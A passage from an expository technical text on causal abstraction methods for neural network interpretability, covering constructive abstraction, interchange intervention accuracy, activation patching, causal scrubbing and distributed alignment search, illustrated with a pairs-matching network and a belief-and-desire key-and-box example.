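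There are two ways to work out what an intervention on the network should do in the high-level model. One can run the altered network and translate its final state, or translate the intervention and run the high-level model with the translated intervention applied. In an exact transformation, both always give the same answer.

The two maps can be undefined for some low-level states and interventions, but they must cover every high-level state and every allowed high-level intervention. Otherwise the folk theory could include predictions about fixing B at 0 when no intervention on the network would count as fixing B at 0.

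The map ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention adds to another, the translation of the first must add to the translation of the second. Rubenstein and colleagues show why with a high-level variable that is the sum of two low-level numbers, the first of which is normally 1. Setting the second number to 0 makes the sum 1. Setting the first number to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second intervention only adds to the first, but its translation, "set the sum to 0", contradicts the earlier translation, "set the sum to 1".

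Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformation is still too easy to satisfy, because it depends so much on which interventions are allowed. For example, suppose the second of two lamps copies the first in one model, while the lamps are independent in another. If an experimenter may set only the first lamp in the copying model, and may set the independent lamps only together and to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Similarly, someone who always changed a network's answer along with its supposed belief couldn't tell whether the belief causes the answer.

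Their remedy is to let τ determine ω. A low-level intervention then counts as fixing B at 0 only if τ maps the network states compatible with it onto exactly the high-level states in which B is 0.

### Constructive abstraction

A high-level variable usually summarizes a group of low-level ones. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model includes only each group's total vote. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing its total, but fixing a single vote has no high-level counterpart because the total still depends on the other 32.

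In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable X has a set of low-level variables Π_X, called its cell, and a function π_X that converts the cell's values into a value of X. Cells can't overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to none of them. The map τ translates a state of the network by applying each function to its cell, and the map ω translates interventions that fix whole cells. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω.

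Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows what goes wrong when cells overlap. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, then at least 2,500 in the left half are black, so we can't set one count freely while holding the other fixed. If belief and desire overlapped like this, we couldn't test the prediction that changing what an agent wants leaves its answer about the key unchanged.

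*Causal Abstraction* breaks every alignment of this kind into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference. Merging values determines how fine-grained the high-level variable is. The paper uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because a target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if a network treats every box on the right alike, its belief variable shouldn't have separate values for oak and cedar boxes.

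### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists devised the task with two pairs of objects, which agree if both are matched or both are mismatched, to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and several other species have not. Geiger and colleagues use a version with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. XNOR gives 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. The high-level model is a small circuit:

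- S₁ = x₁ XNOR x₂ (is the first pair matched?)
- S₂ = x₃ XNOR x₄ (is the second pair matched?)
- C = S₁ XNOR S₂ (do the pairs agree?)

The low-level model is a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, y. Call the first hidden layer h and the second g. Then h = ReLU(xW₁), g = ReLU(hW₂) and y = ReLU(gW₃), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others as they are. The weights are:

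```
W₁ =   1  -1   0   0      W₂ =   1  -1   1   0      W₃ =   1
      -1   1   0   0             1  -1   1   0             1
       0   0   1  -1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
       0   0  -1   1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
```

(Readers may find the last two entries of W₃ printed as 0.99, but the network gives wrong answers without the minus signs.)

The cell for S₁ contains h₁ and h₂, and the cell for S₂ contains h₃ and h₄. Each of these high-level variables is 1 if the two numbers in its cell are equal and 0 if they differ. The cell for C contains only y, and C is 1 if y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer belongs to no cell.

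Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), a matched pair followed by a mismatched one. Multiplying it by W₁ gives (0, 0, −1, 1), which ReLU turns into h = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying h by W₂ gives (−1, 1, 0, 1), so g = (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above 0, so C = 0, meaning the pairs don't agree.

Suppose an experimenter sets h₃ and h₄ to 0. They take those values when the second pair matches, as in the input (1, 1, 0, 0), so this is an interchange intervention. It corresponds to fixing S₂ at 1 in the circuit.

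| | Ordinary run | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| h | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| g | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| y | 0.01 | 0 |
| S₁, S₂, C, translated from the network | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| S₁, S₂, C, computed by the circuit | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

A little algebra covers the remaining cases. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. When the values come from real inputs, each sum is 0 for a matched pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The weights make the output

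y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

This is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The network therefore agrees with the circuit on all 16 inputs and after every intervention that copies the values of one or both cells from other inputs.

The network and the circuit don't agree after every possible intervention. Suppose the first pair is matched and someone sets h₃ and h₄ both to 1, a combination that no input produces. Because they are equal, the translation "equal means matched" gives S₂ = 1, and the circuit predicts C = 1. But q = 2, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is C = 0. For the abstraction to hold, the translation has to be undefined for this combination. Geiger and colleagues allow that, so in this example constructive abstraction covers only the hidden states that inputs can produce.

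### When variables share neurons

The pairs network is tidy because its designers chose the weights. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the same task found no grouping of neurons that worked. But the circuit's structure appeared when they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows what a rotation does. A network outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. It stores the inputs in two neurons, n₁ and n₂, after rotating them by 20 degrees:

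- n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output neuron rotates the numbers back and checks whether they add up to 2. Suppose an experimenter thinks n₁ stores the first input, and copies its value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1). If n₁ did store the first input, the network would now output 1, as it does when both inputs are 1. After the copy, both neurons hold 0.94, which rotates back to about (0.56, 1.20). These add up to about 1.77, so the network outputs 0 instead.

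If the experimenter rotates both states back, copies the first coordinate and then rotates the result forward, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1, as predicted. The network does store each input separately, but each along its own direction that runs across both neurons.

In this theory, a translation is an invertible map from complete states of the low-level model to states described with new variables, so it loses no information. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if some translation in an allowed class 𝒞 re-describes L so that H is a constructive abstraction of the result. Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementation. 𝒞 might, for example, contain only rotations. Learning a suitable rotation from data is a separate problem.

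An intervention on one of the new variables changes only part of what each neuron holds, so it is no longer a hard intervention on neurons. *Causal Abstraction* compares this to fixing one digit of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 4,381 to 7 gives 4,371. As with hard interventions, edits to different digits have the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same digit overwrites the first. A set of operations with these two properties is called an intervention algebra. It makes clear what it means to change a network's belief without changing its desire, even if both are spread over the same neurons.

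Analytic functionalism does not require beliefs and desires to occupy separate neurons, so insisting on constructive abstraction without any translation would be arbitrary. But each additional translation allowed gives a network another chance to pass the test.

### Same behavior, different inner variables

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit for the pairs task:

- T₁ = x₁ XNOR x₂
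- T₂ = (x₁ XNOR x₂) XNOR (x₃ XNOR x₄)
- C = T₂

This circuit gives the same answer as the original on all 16 inputs. T₁ always has the same value as S₁, so a probe trained on T₁ could perfectly predict whether the first pair is matched. But nothing depends on T₁. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), both circuits give 0. Fixing S₁ at 0 in the original circuit changes the answer to 1, because both pairs now count as mismatched, while fixing T₁ at 0 in the second circuit leaves the answer at 0.

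A network could store where the agent should believe the key is, but compute the choice of box and the spoken answer directly from what the agent saw, heard and had to do. It would behave exactly as folk psychology predicts, and a probe would find the stored location. But that location wouldn't affect the choice or the answer, so it wouldn't play the role of a belief.

Under abstraction-under-translation, however, the second circuit does implement the first if 𝒞 includes the translation that keeps T₁ and replaces T₂ with T₁ XNOR T₂. This new variable equals S₂, and the change is reversible. But the translation requires an odd set of interventions. To do the equivalent of fixing S₁ at 1, an experimenter has to fix T₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for T₂ with x₃ XNOR x₄.

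Geiger and colleagues accept that this is implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives the experimenter all the control that the original circuit would give. They also grant that if a child solved the task this way, we might not want to explain her success by saying she represents whether two faces have the same expression. They trace this reluctance to our standards for explanation, since we expect a good explanation to help us predict what the child will do with new objects.

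If the only way to "change the belief" is to rewrite the rule by which the network reaches its decision, the experimenter seems to have supplied the belief's effects. A claim that a network implements a folk theory therefore has to specify which translations between the network and the theory are allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without any restriction, and under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

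### Chalmers's account of implementation

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions between them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is trivially easy to meet. A rock passes through a series of physical states in an hour, and if each whole state counts as a single unit, someone can label the series with the steps of almost any program.

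In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers replied with the combinatorial-state automaton, a model of computation whose state is a list of components. According to Geiger and colleagues, his account requires the physical system to divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the transitions among the components. In the key-and-box example, the combined four-valued variable for belief and desire would be a state of the older, undivided kind. On Chalmers's account, belief and desire would be separate components, and each would need its own part of the system.

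Causal abstraction can easily describe these automata by treating each component as a variable that an intervention can hold fixed. Constructive abstraction is the closest match because its cells are separate parts of the system. Translation is broader because it also allows a variable to be a direction in a network's activation space, which isn't a part in the ordinary sense. The causal definitions also specify which operations on the system count as changing a component.

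Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as a relation between two causal models, so to claim that a physical object implements a causal model, we must first describe the object as one too. Describing a brain this way is a large step that might go wrong, but an artificial network's own arithmetic already provides the description.

### Approximate abstraction

All these definitions are all-or-nothing, but a trained network will rarely match a folk theory perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* turns exact transformation into a score:

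Stat over i ~ P of Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) )

Sim measures how similar, or how far apart, the two results are for a single intervention. P is a probability distribution over interventions. Stat summarizes the values of Sim in one number, such as their average. If Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, and Stat is the average, the score is interchange intervention accuracy.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest distance instead of the average. If distance measures only whether each result is right or wrong, a network that fails on one intervention in a thousand scores as badly as one that always fails. An average suits a theory of tendencies better, but it can hide a systematic failure on a rare kind of case.

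The choice of P can matter even more. Suppose an experimenter tests whether T₁ plays the role of S₁ by copying its value between runs on random inputs. Since nothing depends on T₁, the circuit always gives the answer for the base input. That matches the prediction whenever the first pairs of the base and source inputs are both matched or both mismatched, which is half the time, so T₁ scores 50%. It would score 100% if the experimenter used only such inputs and 0% if the experimenter avoided them. If the base and source inputs are always identical, the score measures only whether the network gets the right answers.

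An imperfect score also leaves open which high-level model to prefer. Suppose a network follows the original circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as matched. A more complicated circuit with this exception built in would fit perfectly. But under that circuit, the network makes no mistake about the pair, because the rule requires treating it as matched. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may be the better explanation, and that it lets us say the network misrepresents the pair. A folk theory must also be allowed to fit imperfectly if it is to distinguish a mistaken belief from a correct belief with strange content.

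### What category theory adds

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation. They restate many of the definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They start from queries, such as "What is the output, given this input and this value for S₂?" A set of translation maps is an abstraction if translating and then answering the high-level query gives the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating. Mathematicians call such a set a natural transformation.

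Researchers can match queries between the network and the high-level model in either direction. The map ω goes upward, from a specific intervention on the network to one on the high-level model. Lorenz and Tull argue that many familiar definitions are more fundamentally downward. An experimenter works downward when they start by asking "What if the belief were different?" and then look up which part of the network to change.

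Beckers and Halpern defined a looser relation, strong abstraction, in which every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart but the high-level variables need not correspond to separate groups of low-level variables. They conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, such groups would always exist anyway. Englberger and Dhami (2025) used category theory to give counterexamples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. A folk theory could therefore be a strong abstraction of a network even if no division of the neurons gave each folk variable its own group.

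Lorenz and Tull's main new idea is a stricter standard, mechanism-level abstraction. It requires the results of interventions to match, and it also requires each rule in the high-level model to correspond to an arrangement of low-level mechanisms that does the same job. The pairs network roughly illustrates this, because the first two columns of W₁ compare the first pair, the last two compare the second pair, and W₂ and W₃ compare the results. For a folk theory, the standard would require identifiable machinery in the network for the rule that people believe what they see, and some for the rule that they act on what they believe. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of abstraction meet this standard.

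## Designing and scoring interchange interventions

A network's response to one interchange intervention may match the folk model's prediction, but this is weak evidence that the site holds the network's belief about the key, because intervening on sites with different functions can produce the same match. A good test uses pairs of stories for which intervening on those other sites would not produce the predicted response.

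### The procedure

1. Write many stories about keys, boxes and errands, and keep those in which the network both opens the correct box and correctly answers where the key is.
2. Choose a site and the folk variable it supposedly corresponds to. Describe the site in a way that applies to every story, such as "layer 12 at the last word before the ending".
3. Pick a base story and a source story. Run the network on the source story and save the state at the site.
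4. Run the network on the base story, overwrite the state at the site with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual. Do this once with each ending, to get the box and the answer.
5. Make the matching change in the folk model. Find the variable's value in the source story, fix it at that value in the base story, and apply the rules.
6. Count a match if the box and the answer both agree with the folk model.
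7. Repeat with other pairs, and divide the number of matches by the number of pairs.

The result is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ over (b, s) in P of 1[ N_site←s(b) = H_X←s(b) ]

P is the set of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. N_site←s(b) is the network's output on the base input when the state at the site comes from the source run. H_X←s(b) is the high-level model's output on the base input when the variable X takes its value from the source input. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sums over all ordered pairs of inputs, or over a random sample of pairs when there are too many.

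Their smallest example shows that IIA can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. A network with two hidden neurons outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true, and it gets all four input combinations right. The hypothesis is that each neuron stores one input. Each neuron scores only 13 out of 16, or 81.25%, because it also carries some information about the other input, and that information affects the output. A neuron with no effect on the output would get 12 out of 16 on the same pairs, so 81% is a weak score.

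The filter in step 1 follows *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and variables in language models. *MIB* drops every example in which the model gets the base or the source prompt wrong. If a network already fails on an unaltered story, a mismatch after the intervention is poor evidence about the site. But the filter can remove a lot of data. Gemma-2 2B solved 65% of the benchmark's addition problems, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B only 37%. An experimenter should therefore report how many stories passed the filter, since the score covers only those.

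The filter also discards some cases that matter for a folk theory. A network might misread a story, open the wrong box to get the key, and then name that box when asked where the key is, just as folk psychology expects of someone with a mistaken belief. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, avoid this problem by taking the expected answer from the model's own response to the source prompt, right or wrong. On science questions, their method tracked the model's own answers better than a method trained on the correct ones. For the misread stories, an experimenter could similarly set B to whatever location the network names.

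Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output. For example, adding an intention between the attitudes and the action in the folk model doesn't change the score for B. The experimenter has to intervene on the intention itself to test whether the network has one.

### One pair of stories

In the base story, the agent sees the key on the left and needs to unlock a door, so B = 0 and D = 0. It opens the left box and says that the key is on the left. In the source story, the agent hears that the key is on the right and needs a coin for a meter, so B = 1 and D = 1. It also opens the left box, but says that the key is on the right. What happens when the experimenter copies a state from the source run into the base run depends on what that state carries:

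| The copied state carries | A (opens) | R (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| The desire | 1 (right) | 0 (left) |
| Both attitudes | 0 (left) | 1 (right) |
| Only the choice of box | 0 (left) | 0 (left) |
| Nothing that matters (an inert site) | 0 (left) | 0 (left) |

If the site carries the belief, the agent should open the right-hand box, although it opened the left-hand one in both original runs. To do so, the network has to combine the source run's belief with the base run's desire, because copying the action from either run would open the left-hand box. This pair is much more informative than one in which the source agent also wants the key, because importing the source run's action would then produce the same behavior as importing its belief.

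The same design works on other tasks. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, a multiple-choice question asks what color coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, so the model answers "C". In the source question, the fourth option is correct and is labeled D. Copying a state that carries the position of the correct option from the source run into the coconut run should make the model answer "A", which it answers in neither original run. Copying a state that carries the finished answer should make it answer "D".

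The key-and-box pair doesn't distinguish a site that carries the choice of box (an action site) from an inert one, because the base and source agents both open the left box. The experimenter can separate the two kinds of site by keeping the base story and using a source agent that hears the key is on the right, wants the key (B = 1, D = 0), and so opens the right-hand box. An action site then gives (A, R) = (1, 0), an inert site still gives (0, 0), and a belief site gives (1, 1).

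### Scoring the rivals in advance

There are four combinations of belief and desire, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Before intervening on the network, an experimenter can work out how many of the 16 pairs each kind of site would pass in a test for belief. In the middle columns below, a pair counts as a pass only if the box and the answer are both as predicted.

| The site carries | Same belief, same desire (4 pairs) | Only beliefs differ (4) | Only desires differ (4) | Both differ (4) | Total (16) | Total if only the box counts (16) |
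|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| The desire | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Both attitudes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the choice of box | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Only the spoken answer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing that matters | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the experimenter scores only the box, an action site passes 8 of the 16 pairs. It passes every pair if all the stories are about unlocking a door, because the agent then always wants the key. Someone who tested only such stories could find where the network stores its next move and mistake it for the belief. If the experimenter also scores the answer, the action site passes only 4 of the 16 pairs.

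An inert site passes 8 of 16 under either scoring method, just as the unused variable T₁ scored 50% in the pairs task. Dropping the pairs with equal beliefs lowers the inert site's score to zero.

Pairs in which both attitudes differ should make up a large part of the test, because every rival in the table fails all of them, provided the answer is scored as well as the box. If only the box is scored, a desire site passes all four pairs, since changing either attitude switches the box.

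Pairs with different beliefs are not enough on their own, though. In this small model, changing the belief always reverses both responses, so a site where any disturbance happened to reverse them would pass all eight of these pairs. It would fail the four pairs in which only the desires differ, because the folk model predicts no change there. The experimenter should report those four separately, since an inert site passes them easily. Stories with more than two boxes also help, because a reversal then no longer picks out a particular box.

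A better baseline than chance is the highest score that any rival hypothesis would get on the same pairs. Guessing the box and the answer at random would be right a quarter of the time, but several rivals in the table get half.

A real example comes from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which includes a task testing whether a model stores a city's country, continent and language separately. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the experimenter swaps, so the answer should change, and half ask about another attribute, so it shouldn't. Whole-state patching copies all three attributes at once. Its average score over layers was between 45% and 53%, close to the 8 out of 16 that a site with both attitudes gets in the table. The score would have been much higher without the prompts where the answer shouldn't change.

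### Choosing the stories

The 16 pairs cover only what the agents believe and want. The stories also need to include both beliefs formed by seeing and beliefs formed by being told, so that a record of only what an agent saw, or only what it was told, isn't mistaken for the belief.

The most useful combination is a base agent that sees the key and a source agent that only hears about it. Suppose the base agent sees the key on the left, and somebody also tells it, truthfully, that the key is on the left. The source agent sees nothing and hears that the key is on the right. The possible results are:

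- If the site carries the belief, the base agent now believes the key is on the right.
- If it carries only a record of what the agent saw, the copied record is empty. The base agent falls back on what it heard, and still believes the key is on the left.
- If it carries only a record of what the agent heard, the copied record has no effect, because the base agent trusts its own eyes.

The hearsay in the base story has to be truthful, because if somebody had told the base agent that the key was on the right, erasing the record of what it saw would have produced the predicted belief by accident.

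The wording should vary too. If the story always mentions the box on the right last, a state that carries "the last box mentioned" would be mistaken for the belief. Mueller and colleagues deal with a similar problem in multiple-choice questions by changing the position of the correct option, the letters labeling the options, or both. They warn that obvious ways of sampling pairs can leave out crucial settings or make them too rare. Random pairing may still be good enough to find a candidate. Muratore and Mathis report that it recovered most of the performance of a method with a curated list, partly because it drew on many more source prompts.

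An experimenter who searches many sites also needs pairs that were not used in the search. A model with 30 layers and ten plausible word positions has 300 sites, and the best of 300 scores will be partly due to luck. In the benchmark's version of a school science test, whole-state patching moved the position of the correct option with an average accuracy of 43% across the layers of Gemma-2, but 74% at the best layer. Someone who saw only the 74% might think whole-state patching worked well in general.

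The benchmark therefore has separate sets of examples for finding a site, tuning the method and testing it, plus a private test set. For one task, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test sets. The benchmark also fixes the source prompts for each base prompt, because a different source can change the task. The competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept that arrangement so that entries would be comparable. For the key and the box, the held-out stories could use new objects, containers and names, which would also test whether the same kind of state carries beliefs about umbrellas as well as keys.

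The number of pairs needed depends on how often the explanation being tested is wrong. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, found that about 30 random interventions were usually enough for their better measures to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. But if an explanation is wrong only on a share p of inputs, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p. If a network treats a locked box differently and one story in a hundred has a locked box, 30 random pairs will probably miss it. Writing locked-box stories on purpose would test this case with fewer pairs.

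### Several sources, and everything else

An interchange intervention can use more than one source. *Causal Abstraction* defines the general case, in which each group of variables takes the values it has on its own source input. In the key-and-box example, the experimenter can copy the belief from one story and the desire from another:

| Run | B | D | A (opens) | R (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
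| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source for the belief | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source for the desire | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction after both copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three original runs gives the predicted pair of responses. Unlike separate swaps, the intervention also tests whether the network can combine a belief and a desire when neither comes from the input story.

The number of such tests grows quickly. A version of the pairs task with three possible shapes in each of four places has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. An experimenter working with a language model can only test a sample of the possible combinations.

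The experimenter can also test whether anything besides belief and desire affects the responses by leaving those two states alone and replacing everything else at that layer with states from the source run. If only belief and desire matter, the responses should not change. For example, if the spoken answer depends partly on a separate record of what the agent saw, swaps at the belief site might still succeed most of the time, but this check would expose the record's influence.

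Méloux and colleagues found that this omission matters. They compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, from a simulated gas to an old microprocessor, and introduced six kinds of error. IIA detected two of the six. A measure they designed detected all six by intervening on several variables at once and on the parts deemed irrelevant in the explanation. One of the errors was a leak through an XOR, the same operation that combines belief and desire in the key-and-box model. Versions of their measure that did not intervene on the supposedly irrelevant parts consistently missed this error.

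They also note that IIA measures only the final outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the intermediate variables behave as the high-level model specifies. In the key-and-box example, an experimenter could also check that the desire state keeps its old value after a swap at the belief site.

### Activation patching

Many researchers call interchange interventions activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats the two names as equivalent, although some people also use "patching" for replacing a state with zeros, an average or noise. Ordinary patching, as in the France and Germany example, measures how far the output moves toward the other prompt's answer, while the test described here compares the output with a causal model's prediction.

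Their advice about prompts carries over, because patching can only find states that deal with the difference between two prompts. If the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching in states from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. They recommend pairs with narrow differences for exploring a network and a wide range of pairs for confirming a hypothesis. An experimenter might use stories that differ only in where the key is to look for candidate sites, and save the full set of pairs for the test.

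Heimersheim and Nanda also explain why the direction of a swap matters. Researchers can insert states from a normal run into a corrupted one and see what restores the behavior, or insert corrupted states into a normal run and see what breaks it. The two methods can find different components. For example, suppose a network stores the location of the key twice, and acts as if the key is on the right whenever *either* copy is "right". Changing one copy from "left" to "right" is enough to change the behavior, but changing one copy from "right" to "left" does nothing. If the network needed *both* copies to be "right", only the change from "right" to "left" would be enough. Using every pair of stories in both directions is therefore worthwhile, because a large gap between the two scores suggests that the site is only part of the occupant.

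Language models do contain backups of this sort. When researchers disable some components, others partly compensate. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. IIA counts only which answer is most probable, so it might miss the remaining 30%. Recording how much the probabilities of "left" and "right" change would reveal a partial effect.

### Causal scrubbing

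Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) takes a nearly opposite approach. It makes only replacements that shouldn't affect the behavior if the hypothesis is true, and makes as many of them as possible at once.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one site carries the belief, another carries the desire, and nothing else matters. The agent in the story believes the key is on the left and wants the key. Scrubbing fills the belief site from a random story whose agent also believes the key is on the left, whatever that agent wants. It fills the desire site from a different story whose agent also wants the key. Everything else comes from other stories chosen at random. If the hypothesis also covers how the network arrives at the belief, scrubbing repeats this process on the states that feed the belief site. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still open the left box and answer "left".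 The score is the share of its normal performance that remains after scrubbing.

An inert site scores badly on this test because, if the real belief is somewhere else, scrubbing replaces it with a random one and performance collapses. The test also penalizes detailed hypotheses. Redwood Research applied it to a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of performance, but the version that combined all their claims preserved only 72%. In a study of how another small model continues repeated text, a simple explanation preserved 35%, and a series of refinements raised this to 86%.

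However, scrubbing never changes a belief, so it can't confirm that a new belief would have the right effects. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as relevant also passes trivially, because it permits no replacements. Like IIA, scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

A researcher on the project later wrote that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these led the group to abandon such research a few months afterwards. The researcher thought others had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad. A practical compromise is to use interchange interventions to check the effects of a belief, and to scramble the rest of the network to check that nothing else produces them.

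### Checking the test on a network with known beliefs

When a site fails the test, the experimenter may have the wrong theory, the wrong site or a mistake in the code. The Stanford AI Lab notes a related limitation: researchers have to guess which alignments to test and can miss a structure that is there. One remedy is to try the procedure on a network whose structure is already known.

Geiger and colleagues build such networks with interchange intervention training. They choose in advance which part of the network should hold each variable, and then perform interchange interventions during training. After each one, they adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's output:

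loss = Σ over (b, s) of Loss( H_X←s(b), N_site←s(b) )

The adjustments reach the weights through both runs, so the network learns to produce a usable state on the source input and to use that state correctly on the base input. If the loss falls to zero on all pairs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network, at least for the variable targeted in training. It can also be an abstraction when the loss is above zero. In the network that scored 81.25%, a single update raised the score to 100% although some loss remained.

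In the key and box example, an experimenter could train one small network to keep the belief and the desire at chosen sites, and another to give the same responses while the state at the supposed belief site has no effect. The first network should pass the test and the second should fail it before anyone relies on the test's result for a language model. As with the pedestrian network, a pass by the first network would not be evidence about ordinary networks.

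Mueller and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They scored how well various methods identified the circuit's connections, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5. Patching each connection individually scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking, while the best method scored 0.81. They suggest that the slow patching method may have scored poorly because it used fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time can misjudge their combined effect. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar check of scrubbing on synthetic graphs. Scrubbing identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong the false ones were, but the paper also reports limitations.

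## Searching for an occupant spread across many neurons

Whole-state patching can't separate a belief from a desire at the same site, because it copies both. A site with both attitudes therefore passes only 8 of the 16 pairs in the test for belief. The experimenter needs to copy only the part of the state that carries the belief. Copying a group of neurons may not work, because two variables can share neurons, as in the earlier example with the 20-degree rotation.

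### Two attitudes in two neurons

Suppose a site has only two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and the network stores the belief B and the desire D there like this (0.71 is short for 1/√2):

- n₁ = 0.71(B − D)
- n₂ = 0.71(B + D)

On a graph with B and D as axes, this rotates every point by 45 degrees. Later layers can undo the rotation, since B = 0.71(n₁ + n₂) and D = 0.71(n₂ − n₁).

The base agent from the earlier example believes the key is on the left and wants the key (B = 0, D = 0), so its neurons hold (0, 0). The source agent believes the key is on the right and wants the coin (B = 1, D = 1), so its neurons hold (0, 1.41). Copying only the source agent's belief into the base agent should make the base agent open the right-hand box and say that the key is on the right.

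| What the experimenter copies | n₁, n₂ afterwards | B, D after turning back | Opens, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | left, left |
| n₂ | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 | left, right |
| Both neurons | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 | left, right |
| The combination 0.71(n₁ + n₂) | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 | right, right |

No choice of neurons gives the right result, although each attitude has its own direction in the network's activation space.

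### Distributed alignment search

A real site has thousands of neurons, and nobody knows the rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples.

Let z_b and z_s be the states at the site in the base run and the source run, each a list of n numbers. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix with n rows and n columns. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without stretching it, and its transpose Qᵀ undoes the change. The experimenter decides how many dimensions, k, to give the high-level variable X, and DAS assigns X the first k coordinates of the rotated state. The swap is:

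z* = Qᵀ [ P Q z_s + (I − P) Q z_b ]

P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to 0, while I − P does the reverse. In other words, the experimenter rotates both states, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The later layers then compute as usual from z*. When k is 1, the formula becomes:

z* = z_b + [ a · (z_s − z_b) ] a

Here a, the first row of Q, is a direction of length 1, and the expression in brackets is the difference between the two states along a. In the two-neuron example, a is (0.71, 0.71) and the difference along it is 1, so z* is (0.71, 0.71), as in the last row of the table.

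The experimenter finds Q by minimizing a loss over many pairs of inputs:

Loss(Q) = − Σ over (b, s) of log p( H_X←s(b) | b, z* )

H_X←s(b) is again the answer the high-level model predicts, and p is the probability the network gives that answer after the swap. The formula is the cross-entropy loss. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. The loss changes smoothly as Q changes, so gradient descent can adjust Q a little at a time. IIA would not work for the search itself, because a tiny rotation usually leaves the number of matches unchanged.

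The search changes only Q, while the network's weights, the high-level model, the site and k stay fixed. Unlike interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights, DAS looks for a structure the network already has.

### The pairs task in a trained network

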